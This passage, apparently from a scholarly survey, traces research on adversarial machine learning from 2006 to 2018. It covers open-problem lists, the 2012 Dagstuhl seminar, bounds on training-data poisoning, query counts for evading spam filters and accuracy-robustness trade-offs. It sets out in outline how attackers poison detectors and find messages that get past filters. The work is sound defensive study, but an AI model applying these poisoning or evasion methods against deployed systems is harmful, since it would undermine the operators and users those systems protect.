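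The group filled in the "influence" half in its contribution to the special issue, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). It pointed out that the kind of control an attacker has over the training data matters, as well as the fraction the attacker controls. If the defender carefully labels the training data by hand, an attacker may be able to write any message but not choose its label. An attacker who sends network packets doesn't fully control when they arrive, since the routers along the way affect the timing. Where the group was unsure, it preferred to overestimate the attacker.

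An attacker may also want to hide an attack, either because it needs time to work or to avoid leaving evidence that leads back to its source. Barreno suggested adding the risk of discovery to the attacker's costs, though he expected those costs to be hard to estimate. This made the 2006 question about detection part of a larger calculation, in which a defence that catches only some attacks might still be enough if attackers lose a lot when caught.

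He also described a case in which the goal is to keep what a filter has learned secret. A hospital's spam filter trained on the staff's e-mail may hold medical information in its internal state, and an attacker might want that information for its own sake.

**Technologies for secure learning.** The last direction was to build learners that work in adversarial environments. Barreno's thesis gives the example of choosing between one spam filter trained on everybody's mail and a separate filter for each user. A personal filter learns what one person's mail normally looks like, which might expose a targeted attack. A shared filter is trained on more data and should detect an indiscriminate attack sooner. If both guesses are right, a system that combines the two should do better than either.

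Barreno tested a shared model, a personal model and a combination of the two on nine e-mail viruses. Overall, the combined model did about as well as the shared one, but the results varied by virus. The combined model missed 3% of the messages sent by the BubbleBoy virus, against 7% for the shared model and 21% for the personal one. On MyDoom.b, the personal model did best, missing 9% against 22% and 26% for the other two. Barreno had only 50 messages to adapt to each new user, and thought that more data and better features might help. The experiment could not settle the question about targeted attacks, because these viruses sent themselves to whoever was in the address book.

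"Technologies" is the hardest of the three directions to mark as solved, because someone can always build a better learner. The other two directions provide a standard for judging learners. A secure learner needs a bound that covers attackers with realistic capabilities, and any loss of accuracy must be acceptable to users. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues called their own work on defences "more tentative" than the rest.

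### Sharper questions in 2010

That paper also stated that an attacker can easily break the stationarity assumption, and that the "crux of the secure learning problem" is what to do then. This diagnosis is useful, but the problem is too broad for anyone to report having solved it.

When the special issue appeared in November 2010, Laskov and Lippmann named three remaining challenges: predicting how the arms races would develop, finding defences that stay effective for a long time, and handling the huge amounts of data on the internet. Predicting arms races was a less ambitious goal than avoiding them, which had been the hope in 2006, though perhaps a realistic one. Scale was a new concern, and it rules out some defences that would otherwise be attractive. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe a defence for spam filters that trains the filter with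 and without each new message and discards the message if it does too much harm. A small office could do this, but a large mail provider would have trouble retraining for every message it receives.

By far the most precise list came from a workshop on privacy and security in data mining. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, asked ten numbered questions about an attacker who sends test messages. The attacker has an ideal message that the filter blocks, and every change to it has a cost. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost at which any message gets through. The attacker is content with a message that gets through and costs at most

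(1 + ε) × MAC

If the smallest successful disguise changes 10 words and ε is 0.1, the attacker only needs to find one that changes at most 11. In this theory, a family of filters is easy to evade if the number of test messages the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features D and with log(1/ε).

Half of the questions concern how far the theory extends. Researchers already had efficient attacks on filters whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The best known attack for a convex blocked region used close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. For a convex accepted region, the number grew roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features, and D⁵ is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features. Nelson and colleagues asked for attacks and lower bounds that match. They also asked which non-convex filters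 are easy to evade, and when evading a filter is as hard as reconstructing it completely.

The other five problems change the attacker or the filter. Nelson and colleagues asked how much an attacker with similar data could learn about a filter by training a copy and studying that. Some filters might return a score as well as a verdict. If such a filter adds up weights, an attacker could work out all of them, which for the five-word filter would take six messages, one empty and one for each word. Nelson and colleagues asked what effect other kinds of feedback would have. They also asked whether randomised filters are provably harder to evade, a more exact form of the 2006 question about randomness. Another problem was how an attacker who knows which list of features would get through can write a real e-mail that produces it. The last was what happens when the filter retrains on the attacker's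 own test messages. It might learn the true boundary, or the attacker might mislead it and evade it at the same time.

A theorem could settle most of these questions, which is a great advance on "Can we avoid arms races?" But they focus on evasion, with poisoning appearing only in the last one, and they assume the attacker has a particular kind of goal.

### The 2011 paper

Huang and colleagues criticised that idea themselves a year later. A filter may have hundreds of thousands of features, so even a polynomial number of test messages may be too many. A real spammer also doesn't need the disguise that alters the message least, only one that alters it little enough. They therefore asked instead how far an attacker can reduce the alteration with a fixed number of test messages, how much each test message helps, and which strategy is best. These questions are more useful to a mail provider,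 because it can limit the number of test messages. They also reported that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion.

They put the whole subject into a formal game, building on the one in the group's 2010 paper:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_train for corrupting the training data and a procedure A_eval for corrupting the data on which the system will work. The attacker may know H.
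3. The learner produces a rule f from the corrupted training data.
4. The players compare f(x) with the true label y for each example in the corrupted evaluation data.

An exploratory attack does not use A_train. The other two axes of the 2006 scheme determine which errors the attacker wants in step 4. The defender wants an H that predicts well whatever the attacker chooses. No defender can achieve this against an attacker without limits, so Huang and colleagues described two common kinds of limit. Under the insertion model, the attacker can add a few data points of any kind, as a spammer does. Under the alteration model, the attacker can change every data point, but only by a limited amount, like someone adding traffic to a busy network. A guarantee that holds under one model does not automatically hold under the other.

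The game clarifies the problem but does not solve it. It also has only one round of training, while most of the systems in question retrain. Huang and colleagues called retraining perhaps the least well understood part of the subject. If a detector keeps all its old data, the attacker needs exponentially more effort to shift it, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. If it discards old data, it adapts faster, but the attacker has less data to outweigh. They wrote that secure retraining in general "remains an open issue", five years after the first list of open problems had included the need for a strategy.

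Privacy had grown from Barreno's hospital example into a third type of security violation, alongside integrity and availability. Here the field had something it lacked elsewhere, a definition of success that many theorists accepted. A randomised procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any output t,

Pr(M(D₁) = t) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D₂) = t)

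This ε is a privacy level and is unrelated to the ε in the evasion problem. When it is small, the output is almost equally likely whether or not one person's record changes, so an observer learns very little about that person. The remaining problems were to make practical learning algorithms private, to understand how much privacy reduces their usefulness, and to work out how privacy relates to robust statistics and other theory. Huang and colleagues also left insider attacks for later work, including those by webmail users who deliberately mislabel messages.

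### Who wrote the lists

Apart from what Laskov and Lippmann wrote, all of this came from one group. The table shows the authors of its five joint papers.

| Authors | 2006 | AISec 2008 | *Machine Learning* 2010 | Evasion questions, 2010 | AISec 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph, Nelson, Tygar | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Barreno | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Rubinstein | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
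| Huang | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Bartlett, Chi, Saini | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Sears | yes | – | – | – | – |

Tygar also supervised Barreno's thesis, and Joseph was on the committee. By 2011 the group had spread out, with Rubinstein at Microsoft Research, but its members kept working together. *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (2019), a book chapter on future directions, is by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar.

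A problem's appearance on four of these lists mostly means that the same three people still thought it important. The call from Laskov and Lippmann is better evidence, because they worked elsewhere and wrote it before most of the Berkeley papers existed. Like the Berkeley lists, it includes the need to measure an attacker's effort. Even this agreement is not fully independent, since the 2006 paper had already been published and included a bound on effort. The two groups also grew closer later. In 2011, Huang and colleagues thanked Laskov, his co-author Kloft and Battista Biggio for discussions that had influenced their thinking. Biggio had proposed randomised classifiers as a defence against evasion. The questions that someone running a filter would probably ask first, about the price of a defence and whether it can handle the volume of data, came from Laskov and Lippmann.

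## The 2012 Dagstuhl seminar and the combined list of problems

The NIPS workshop and the AISec meetings each lasted a day, but in September 2012 many of the same people spent most of a week together at Schloss Dagstuhl. They met for a Perspectives Workshop, the centre's format for taking stock of a field, which leads to a published manifesto. Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley, Pavel Laskov of Tübingen and Fabio Roli of Cagliari organised it, with Blaine Nelson as coordinator.

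Some later papers wrongly date the meeting to 2013. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) gives the dates as 9 to 14 September 2012 and lists a German radio interview with Laskov from 12 September. The mistake probably comes from the publication dates of two documents by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013), both titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*. One is a 22-page report in an issue labelled September 2012 but published in 2013, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *BibTeX Export for Dagstuhl Reports, Volume 2, Issue 9* (2013). The other is a 30-page manifesto from 2013, though the complete issue that contains it, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Manifestos, Volume 3, Issue 1*, is dated 2014.

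### Who came and what they discussed

The centre lists 29 people, 24 of them from universities.

| Employer | People |
|---|---|
| University of Cagliari | Biggio, Fumera, Giacinto, Roli |
| University of California, Berkeley | Joseph, Schwartz, Tygar |
| University of Tübingen | Laskov, Nelson, Srndic |
| EPFL, Lausanne | Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa |
| University of Erlangen-Nürnberg | Freiling, Zwanger |
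| Ten other universities | Bockermann (Dortmund), Cárdenas (Texas at Dallas), Patrick Chan (South China University of Technology), Greenstadt (Drexel), Lowd (Oregon), Mrdovic (Sarajevo), Raciti (Linköping), Rieck (Göttingen), Scheffer (Potsdam), State (Luxembourg) |
| Companies | Brückner (SoundCloud), Ratliff (Google), Rubinstein (Microsoft) |
| Research laboratory | Lippmann (MIT Lincoln Laboratory) |
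| Government | Krawczyk (BSI, the German office for information security) |

The participants were a broader group than the Berkeley researchers who had written most of the earlier lists. They included Lowd, Brückner, Scheffer and Lippmann, who had all worked on the subject elsewhere. Still, a third of the participants worked at Cagliari, Berkeley or Tübingen, as did all the organisers. Of the four papers in the 2010 special issue, only the one by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had any authors at Dagstuhl.

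Participants gave 22 invited talks. Joseph and colleagues list subjects including adversarial and game-theoretic learning, measures for security evaluation, privacy-preserving learning, digital forensics and identifying the author of a text. They also list data sanitization, which means cleaning the training data, as Cretu and colleagues had tried to do with their voting micro-models. Another subject was collective classification, which labels linked items together, as the WITCH method did with websites. There were also talks on detecting adversarial advertisements and on learning for offensive security, in which the attacker uses the learner.

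The participants also split into three working groups. One discussed how security practitioners were using machine learning at the time, and another discussed the methods and difficulties of learning under attack. The last tried to identify future applications that would benefit from secure learning.

### Distrust, transparency and the operator

According to Schloss Dagstuhl, a major concern throughout the week was uneasiness with machine learning and a reluctance to use it in security applications. A computer that learns from attacks lets attackers influence what it learns. Participants thought that learning methods needed to offer better transparency, interpretability and trust. That November, the website of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, a German newspaper, ran a story on the subject under a more confident headline, "With every cyberattack the computer gets smarter".

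CPS-VO's *Panel*, an undated panel abstract from the website of a research network on cyber-physical systems, says that researchers themselves viewed learning in security with "deep distrust" after more than twenty years of work on it. One reason it gives is that learned detectors are hard to interpret. An administrator can read a hand-written rule and see why it raised an alarm, but a learned detector may base the same alarm on thousands of small weights, so the administrator must either trust it or start an investigation from nothing. The panel's organisers added that nobody knew how the results would hold up against adversaries who adapt, because all the evaluations used ordinary malicious programs that made no attempt to fool the learner. If so, the distrust was partly justified, and better explanations alone would not have removed it.

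Explanations can save a security team most of the time it spends checking alarms. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of them attacks, and a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 1,010 alarms, of which about one in 100 is real. At five minutes an alarm, checking them takes 84 hours every day. If the detector gave a reason for each alarm that let someone dismiss a false one in 30 seconds, checking them would take a little over eight hours, or one person's working day. Without reasons, the staff would probably switch the detector off, even though it catches every attack.

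Many participants also asked how to bring human operators into the learning process to guide it, interpret its results and prevent unintended consequences. Operators can do these things only if they understand what the learner is doing. In the earlier example of the five-word spam filter, the flood of fake meeting notes turned three weights from negative to positive. An operator who looked at the weights before the new version went live would have seen that something was wrong. With hundreds of thousands of weights and an attacker who moves them slowly, inspecting them by eye would help much less, so the operator would need software to pick out the suspicious changes.

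Attackers can also target the operators. An attacker who can trigger false alarms at will can hide real ones among them, and operators who label examples under that pressure will put mistakes into the training data.

Another difficulty is that explanations also help any attacker who reads them. Nelson and colleagues had pointed out in 2010 that an attacker could reconstruct a simple filter from its scores, and a list of the words that got a message blocked would be nearly as useful. Explanations would therefore have to go to the operator and not to the sender. This is easy enough when a company runs its own detector, but harder for a mail service, where anyone can open an account and see how the filter treats messages.

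It is uncertain how widespread the reluctance was. Only four of the 29 participants worked for a company or a government office, so most of what the group knew about practitioners' attitudes was probably second-hand. But the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little security staff wanted their products.

### The adversary as a player in a game

On the technical side, participants discussed how to include the adversary in the learning problem itself, and how to design algorithms by game theory so that they come with security guarantees. The simplest version has the defender choose a rule f from a family F, after which the attacker chooses an attack a from a set A of permitted attacks:

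minimise over f in F: max over a in A of harm(f, a)

An example with invented numbers shows where the guarantee comes from. A mail provider can choose between two filters, and spammers can either misspell words or add innocent ones. The table gives the share of spam that each filter misses.

| | Spammers misspell words | Spammers add innocent words | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter P | 2% | 60% | 60% |
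| Filter Q | 10% | 15% | 15% |

A provider that plans for the worst case picks filter Q and can promise to miss at most 15%. This holds even if the spammers know which filter they face, because the calculation already assumes they choose the most damaging attack. By contrast, the adversary-aware filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested in 2004 relied on the adversary not knowing about it.

The promise covers only the attacks in A. If spammers start putting their text into pictures, the 15% no longer applies. The choice of A therefore matters at least as much as the mathematics, and it depends on a judgement about what attackers will do.

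The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, but spammers want to make money. If messages padded with innocent words put customers off, spammers will misspell words instead, and the provider would have done better with filter P. In a more realistic game, each player has separate goals, and the solution is an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. This can avoid needless caution, but the provider has to know what the attack costs the spammer and what it earns, which Barreno had expected to be hard to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the provider may be using filter P when the padded messages arrive. A game may also have several equilibria, and a defender who plays one while the attacker plays another has no guarantee.

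The pessimistic version is therefore the safer basis for a security guarantee, though it loses some accuracy when nobody mounts the worst-case attack. Neither version by itself deals with a filter that keeps retraining.

Joseph and colleagues wrote that there had so far been limited research into learning methods with provable robustness guarantees. Among the open problems in secure learning, they stressed "new formal approaches with provable security guarantees". The organisers had an interest in saying so, since they were among the people who would do the work, and they called secure learning a "lucrative open research area" in their report. But the publications of the previous eight years support their claim. A few proofs existed for simple cases, but none covered a learner in ordinary use against a realistic attacker.

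### What "secure" should mean, and how to test for it

A guarantee that a learning algorithm is secure requires a definition of "secure". Schloss Dagstuhl lists the need for "a proper characterization of a security objective for learning" among the seminar's themes, along with benchmarks to assess how secure an algorithm is. Cryptographers have agreed definitions of what it means to break a cipher. For a spam filter, "secure" might mean that it misses few spam messages even when spammers can change up to ten words, that a spammer needs many test messages to find a version that gets through, or that an attack costs more than it earns.

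The choice of definition can change which of two filters is better. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the maximum entropy filter was harder to beat than naive Bayes for an attacker with no access, but easier for one who could send test messages. A claim that one filter is more secure than another has no definite meaning unless it specifies the attacker's access, the permitted changes and the harm that counts.

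The game that Huang and colleagues set out in 2011 has a place for all of these, but people have to fill them in for each application. That may be the best anyone can do, since a hospital and a shopping site lose different things when a filter fails, and one definition for both could be too vague to use. But without at least a shared form for stating the objective, results from different papers are hard to compare. In 2017, the organisers of the NeurIPS workshop on learning and security still listed the lack of clear formal definitions suited to learning systems among the field's difficulties. In 2022, participants at another Schloss Dagstuhl meeting, *Dagstuhl Seminar 22281*, were asking whether machine learning can be secure in all settings.

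Benchmarks are a separate difficulty, because an attacker responds to the program being tested. In most of machine learning, a benchmark is a stored set of examples, the same for every program, and cannot respond in this way. If the organisers add a fixed collection of attacks, designers will train against it, and a high score will show only that they did so, as with Lowd and Meek's retrained filters.

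The alternative is to have someone design a new attack for each defence. This tests security much better, but it is a poor way to rank defences because the scores depend on each attacker's skill and patience. A defence might rank first because its attacker gave up early. A usable benchmark would probably need both a fixed part for comparison and an open part in which anyone can try to lower a defence's score for as long as it remains in use.

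### Applications outside computer security

Joseph and colleagues also listed areas outside computer security where the same problems could arise: social media spam, plagiarism detection, authorship identification, copyright enforcement, sentiment analysis and computer vision, especially in biometrics, which identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features.

In all of these applications, somebody gains when the program gets the answer wrong. A student who rewords a copied essay to pass a plagiarism checker is practising evasion, as is someone who distorts a film's soundtrack so that copyright software doesn't recognise it. Sentiment analysis estimates from text whether people like a product, and a company can distort the estimate by posting fake praise. If the program also trains on those posts, the company is poisoning it as well. A face-recognition system that updates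 its stored picture of a user after each successful login is vulnerable to the same gradual manipulation that Barreno and colleagues described for intrusion detectors.

Authorship identification is an odd item on the list because the "adversary", a person who disguises their writing style, may be a whistleblower hiding from an employer. A more secure learner would then help the employer. In this literature, "adversary" means only someone who wants the system to fail, regardless of whether it ought to succeed.

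Many of these programs also differ from spam filters in how easily an attacker can practise. A student who can buy access to the plagiarism checker gets as many tries as the money allows, while an impostor at a border gate may get only one. Researchers count test messages in the theory of evasion for this reason, and the theory suggests that a recognition method that is safe enough in one setting could be easy to evade in another.

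### Ten problems from the documents of 2006 to 2013

No document of the period contains all the problems that its researchers left open. Drawn together, they come to ten:

1. limits on the harm that poisoning can do
2. the effort that evasion needs
3. the value of an attacker's knowledge and access
4. the accuracy that robustness costs
5. learning methods with provable guarantees
6. defences that outlast adaptive attackers
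7. a security objective and benchmarks
8. the privacy of training data
9. transparency and the operator's role
10. internet-scale data

The table below shows where each problem came from. "Yes" means the problem appears in the document in roughly this form. "Part" means a narrower or vaguer version appears, or the subject comes up but is not framed as a question. The 2008 AISec column covers both the open-problems paper by Barreno and colleagues and Barreno's thesis. The special-issue column covers Laskov and Lippmann's introduction and the Berkeley paper.

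| Problem | 2006 paper | 2008 call | AISec 2008 and thesis | Special issue 2010 | Evasion questions 2010 | AISec 2011 | Dagstuhl 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm from poisoning | part | part | yes | – | part | yes | part |
| 2. Effort of evasion | part | yes | part | – | yes | yes | – |
| 3. Knowledge and access | yes | – | yes | part | yes | yes | – |
| 4. Cost in accuracy | part | yes | – | – | – | part | – |
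| 5. Provable guarantees | part | – | part | – | part | yes | yes |
| 6. Lasting defences | yes | – | part | yes | – | yes | part |
| 7. Objective and benchmarks | part | part | – | – | – | – | yes |
| 8. Privacy | – | – | part | – | – | yes | part |
| 9. Transparency and operators | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| 10. Internet-scale data | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – |

Some of these marks are debatable. Dagstuhl gets a "part" for poisoning because of the talks on data sanitization, and for privacy because of the talks on privacy-preserving learning. The 2006 paper gets a "part" for provable guarantees because it called for a proof about how much a learner leaks. Such a guarantee would slow an attacker down but wouldn't limit the damage. Under stricter marking, several of these would become dashes, but at least two documents would still pose each of problems 2, 3, 5 and 6 in full.

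Counting the marks would be a poor way to rank the problems, because many of the documents share authors. Problem 9 appears in full only once, yet whether a security team used a learner at all would depend on it. It appears late, in the first of these documents from a meeting with a group dedicated to practitioners' use of learning. Problem 10 appears only because Laskov and Lippmann raised it in 2010. At Dagstuhl, the ability to handle large amounts of data came up only as an advantage of learning.

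A few questions from the earlier lists have no row of their own. Detecting an attacker by the traces of an attack belongs under problem 6, because a detection rule is useful only while it keeps working against attackers who know about it. Whether randomised filters are harder to evade belongs under problem 2 when the question is how much harder, and under problem 5 when the goal is a proof. Turning a list of features into a real e-mail is part of the effort of evasion.

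### The tests for a solution

Each problem can have one of three verdicts:

- **Answered:** the question as asked has an accepted answer.
- **Partly answered:** the question has an accepted answer only for restricted models or attackers.
- **Open:** the question has no answer that holds up in use.

The problems require different kinds of answers. A theorem can settle how much effort evasion takes, but showing that operators understand a detector needs other evidence.

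| Problem | What an answer would have to provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A bound on the harm for learners in common use, low enough to rely on, and attacks that come close to it |
| 2 | The number of changes or test messages that an attacker needs against common kinds of model, with matching upper and lower limits |
| 3 | The difference that each piece of knowledge or access makes to an attack, and whether any secret can work like a cryptographic key |
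| 4 | The lowest error on honest data that is possible at a given strength of attack |
| 5 | A training method with a proof that covers realistic attackers, at an accuracy that users accept |
| 6 | A defence that still works after capable attackers who know it have had a long time to break it |
| 7 | A definition of security that researchers share, and a test that predicts how systems do under real attack |
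| 8 | A definition of privacy, and learners that satisfy it and remain useful |
| 9 | Explanations that demonstrably help operators catch errors and attacks, without helping attackers as much |
| 10 | Defences that run at the volume of a large provider and still protect it |

A negative result can also answer a problem on the list. A proof that robustness always requires giving up some accuracy would answer problem 4, and a proof that no lasting defence can exist would answer problem 6. A long run of broken defences does not prove this and leaves problem 6 open.

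An experiment counts as evidence for a defence only if the attacker knew the defence and designed the attack to defeat it. This test would disqualify most evaluations from the period, but under a weaker one, defences would get credit for being new.

"Partly answered" is a broad category, and by these tests five of the ten problems were already in it by the end of 2012. Kearns and Li's theorem and the bound for the sphere detector partly answered problem 1. Lowd and Meek, and later Nelson and colleagues, had answers to problem 2 for linear filters and for those with a convex region. For problem 3, experiments had measured the value of test messages against two spam filters. Dekel and colleagues had made progress toward problem 5 with a guarantee against a limited number of deleted features. Differential privacy supplied a definition for problem 8, but few practical learners met it.

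The other five were open. Google's spam filter already worked at the scale described in problem 10, but its catch rate did not measure how well it resisted a determined attacker.

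## What theory has since settled

Mathematics could in principle settle five of the ten problems: the harm that poisoning can do, the effort that evasion needs, the accuracy lost in making a model robust, learning methods with provable guarantees, and the privacy of training data. Researchers have proved a good deal about all five. Most of the proofs assume limits on what the attacker may do, and their results hold only under those limits.

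### How far poisoning can move a learner

An answer to problem 1 would be a bound B(α) on the extra error an attacker can cause by controlling a fraction α of the training data, along with an attack that comes close to it. Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed a procedure for finding such bounds. The analyst writes down how the learner trains and what the attacker wants, lists the attacker's constraints, works out the best attack within them, and calculates the most it can gain. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, explained why such bounds are needed. Experiments alone can't establish security, because it depends on what could happen and not on what happens on average.

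Kloft and Laskov applied the procedure to the detector that Barreno and colleagues had studied in 2006, which accepts anything within a radius r of the average of its training data. The 2006 analysis assumed that the detector keeps all its data. Kloft and Laskov limited it to n points, with each new point replacing an old one, so that it could adapt to changing traffic.

In the simplest version, the detector discards one point's worth of the current average c, and a new point x moves the average to

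c + (x − c)/n

The detector learns only from points it accepts, so x can be at most r away from c. As in 2006, the attacker does best by placing x on the edge of the sphere, on the side of the malicious input. This moves the centre by r/n. Since n stays the same, every later point moves it just as far:

shift after i poisoned points = r × i/n

A shift of 5r therefore takes 5n points. If the detector keeps everything, the k-th poisoned point makes up only 1/(n + k) of the average, and the shifts add up to

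r × [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)] ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n)

This reproduces the 2006 bound, under which a shift of 5r takes at least n(e⁵ − 1) points, or about 147n. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 poisoned points against the detector that discards old points and at least 147,000 against the one that keeps them.

Choosing more cleverly which point to discard doesn't help. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov argued that discarding the oldest is no safer. Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one preserves the variety of the data, but in their simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and with many features it moved faster than under the simplest rule. They also tested the attack on real web traffic, with 250 stored requests and one exploit from each of 20 classes. The shift again grew linearly,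 at about half the rate of the simplest rule.

All of this assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that a fraction ν of the new points are poisoned and the rest are honest. Honest points pull the average back to where it started. When the centre has moved by D radii, a poisoned point adds 1/n radii and an honest one takes away D/n on average. The two balance when

ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν/(1 − ν)

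An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centre by no more than about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. With half the traffic the limit is one radius, and moving the centre five radii would take five-sixths of the traffic. When ν, the attacker's share of the traffic, is small, this guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one, because a longer attack doesn't raise the limit.

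The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest points, but a sphere that has moved will start to reject some, so honest points pull it back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov dealt with this by limiting false alarms. If more than a fraction α of honest traffic raises an alarm, the detector reloads a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. With ν at 5% and α at 1%, the limit on the shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii.

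The proof assumes that all honest points come from one fixed distribution, but the detector has a limited memory because honest traffic changes. When the traffic changes, the centre has to follow it, and the bound doesn't cover an attacker who uses that movement to conceal a push on the centre. The owner of a quiet website may also be unable to guarantee that an attacker will never send more than 5% of the traffic.

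According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, researchers before 2012 had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. The theory has since advanced in two areas.

One advance has been in robust statistics. If 5% of a set of normally distributed readings are poisoned, all in the same direction, the median moves by only about 0.066 standard deviations. But a learner has many features, and if it takes the median of each one separately, the small errors add up. Over 10,000 features the total displacement is 0.066 × √10,000, or 6.6 standard deviations. In 2016 Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Lai, Rao and Vempala, found efficient methods of estimating the average whose error hardly depends on the number of features. The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses the fact that a small number of points can't move an average far without increasing the variation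 in that direction. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, discards extreme points along it if the variation is larger than honest data would produce, and repeats. The analyst has to know roughly how honest data vary, which is hard for e-mail because a few honest users who write in an unusual language could look just like poison.

The other advance covers any model, including neural networks. Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote, an approach similar to Cretu and colleagues' micro-models. A poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 40 of 50 models classify a message as spam and 10 do not, 14 poisoned examples can narrow the vote to 26 against 24 but can't change the result.

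This proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, but even when all 50 models agree, the method can certify a verdict against only 24 poisoned examples, or 0.024% of a training set of 100,000 messages. Splitting the training set into more parts would raise the limit, but each model would then learn from less data. A mail provider whose attackers send thousands of messages would get little protection from this method. Researchers now have tight bounds for averages and usable ones for votes, but still lack a good bound for a single large model trained on all the data.

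### How many test messages evasion takes

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, gave problem 2 its standard form. If x* is the blocked message that the attacker would ideally send, the cost of an altered version x is

cost(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − x*_d|

Here x_d is the value of feature d, and c_d is what it costs to change that feature by one unit. As before, the attacker is content with any message that gets through at up to (1 + ε) times the minimal adversarial cost. The number of test messages needed depends on the number of features D and on L, the number of times the attacker has to halve the uncertainty about the cost:

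L = log₂ [log₂(C_high/C_low) / log₂(1 + ε)], rounded up

C_high is the cost of a version known to get through, and C_low is a cost known to be too low. If C_high is 100, C_low is 1 and ε is 0.1, L is 6.

If the blocked region is convex, the attacker can find out whether any change of cost C would work by testing only the 2D messages that spend the whole budget on raising or lowering one feature. If the filter blocks all of these, by convexity it also blocks every mixture of them, so no change of cost C can succeed and the attacker tries a higher cost. If one of the messages gets through, the attacker tries a lower cost. With D = 1,000 features and L = 6 costs to try, this takes at most 2 × 1,000 × 6 = 12,000 test messages.

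Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D messages, or 1,000 in this case. The number of messages their more refined search needs grows as L + √L × D, which is close to the minimum when L is large. At L = 6 its worst case is almost the same as the simple search's, so the refinement mainly helps an attacker who wants great precision.

The message this search finds differs from the original in only one feature, so a spammer might end up adding the word "meeting" 40 times. The cost formula rates this as no worse than adding 40 different words, but a human reader or a second filter would notice it at once. The theorem is correct, but the cost formula is a crude model of what spammers care about.

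The problem is harder when the accepted region is the convex one, as it is for the sphere detector. The region may come close to x* somewhere between the single-feature changes, so testing those changes doesn't show how close it comes. Nelson and colleagues used a random walk to collect sample points inside the accepted region, cut away the part of the region that was too far from x*, and repeated the process. This method needs about D⁵ test messages, the figure mentioned earlier, for each of the L steps. Nelson and colleagues did not prove that a better method is impossible, and an attacker who knew that the region was a sphere could locate it with far fewer messages.

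Neither attack reconstructs the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a longer version of the work, explains that estimating the whole boundary is hard in general, but that the attacker needs only one good point on the other side of it. A filter that is too complicated to copy is therefore not necessarily safe.

The results assume a fixed, deterministic filter and an attacker who knows the features, can submit any combination of them and sees every verdict. Later work dealt with some cases in which the filter behaves randomly. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a game-theoretic analysis in which the defender's best policy tended to be one of two extremes. The defender should choose uniformly at random against targeted attacks, ignoring how accurate each option is, and should not randomise at all against indiscriminate attacks. This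 partly answers the 2006 question of how much randomness is best, but only within that model of the attacker.

The regions on both sides of a neural network's boundary are generally nonconvex, so the bounds don't apply to these models. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of a common kind of network, such as whether any input within given limits produces a given output, is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. This difficulty mostly affects defenders, who need to know that no sufficiently small alteration will succeed, because an attacker needs only one and can often find it without solving the problem exactly. For neural networks, problem 2 still has no pair of upper and lower bounds like the one for convex regions.

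### The accuracy that robustness costs

Problem 4 asks for the smallest possible error on honest data among all the classifiers that withstand a given attack:

minimise over f: error(f) subject to error under attack(f) ≤ t

Here t is the error the user is willing to accept under attack. Laskov and Lippmann raised the question in 2008, but no one proved a general theorem on it during the period. In 2016, *SoK* still described the tensions between a model's complexity, accuracy and resilience as "possibly unavoidable".

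Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that trade-offs between accuracy and robustness to attack are unavoidable in at least one hypothetical setting. In an e-mail version of that setting, each message carries one strong clue that the attacker can't reverse and that points to the right class 95% of the time. It also carries 100 weak clues, each averaging 0.3 in spam and −0.3 in legitimate mail, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but a filter that adds up all 100 is right 99.9% of the time.

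If an attacker shifts every weak clue by 0.6, which is less than its ordinary variation, the weak clues in spam look exactly like those in legitimate mail, and vice versa. The filter that adds them up is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A filter that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

No clever combination can avoid the choice. If the strong clue is right with probability p, and a filter's error on honest mail is δ, then

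accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

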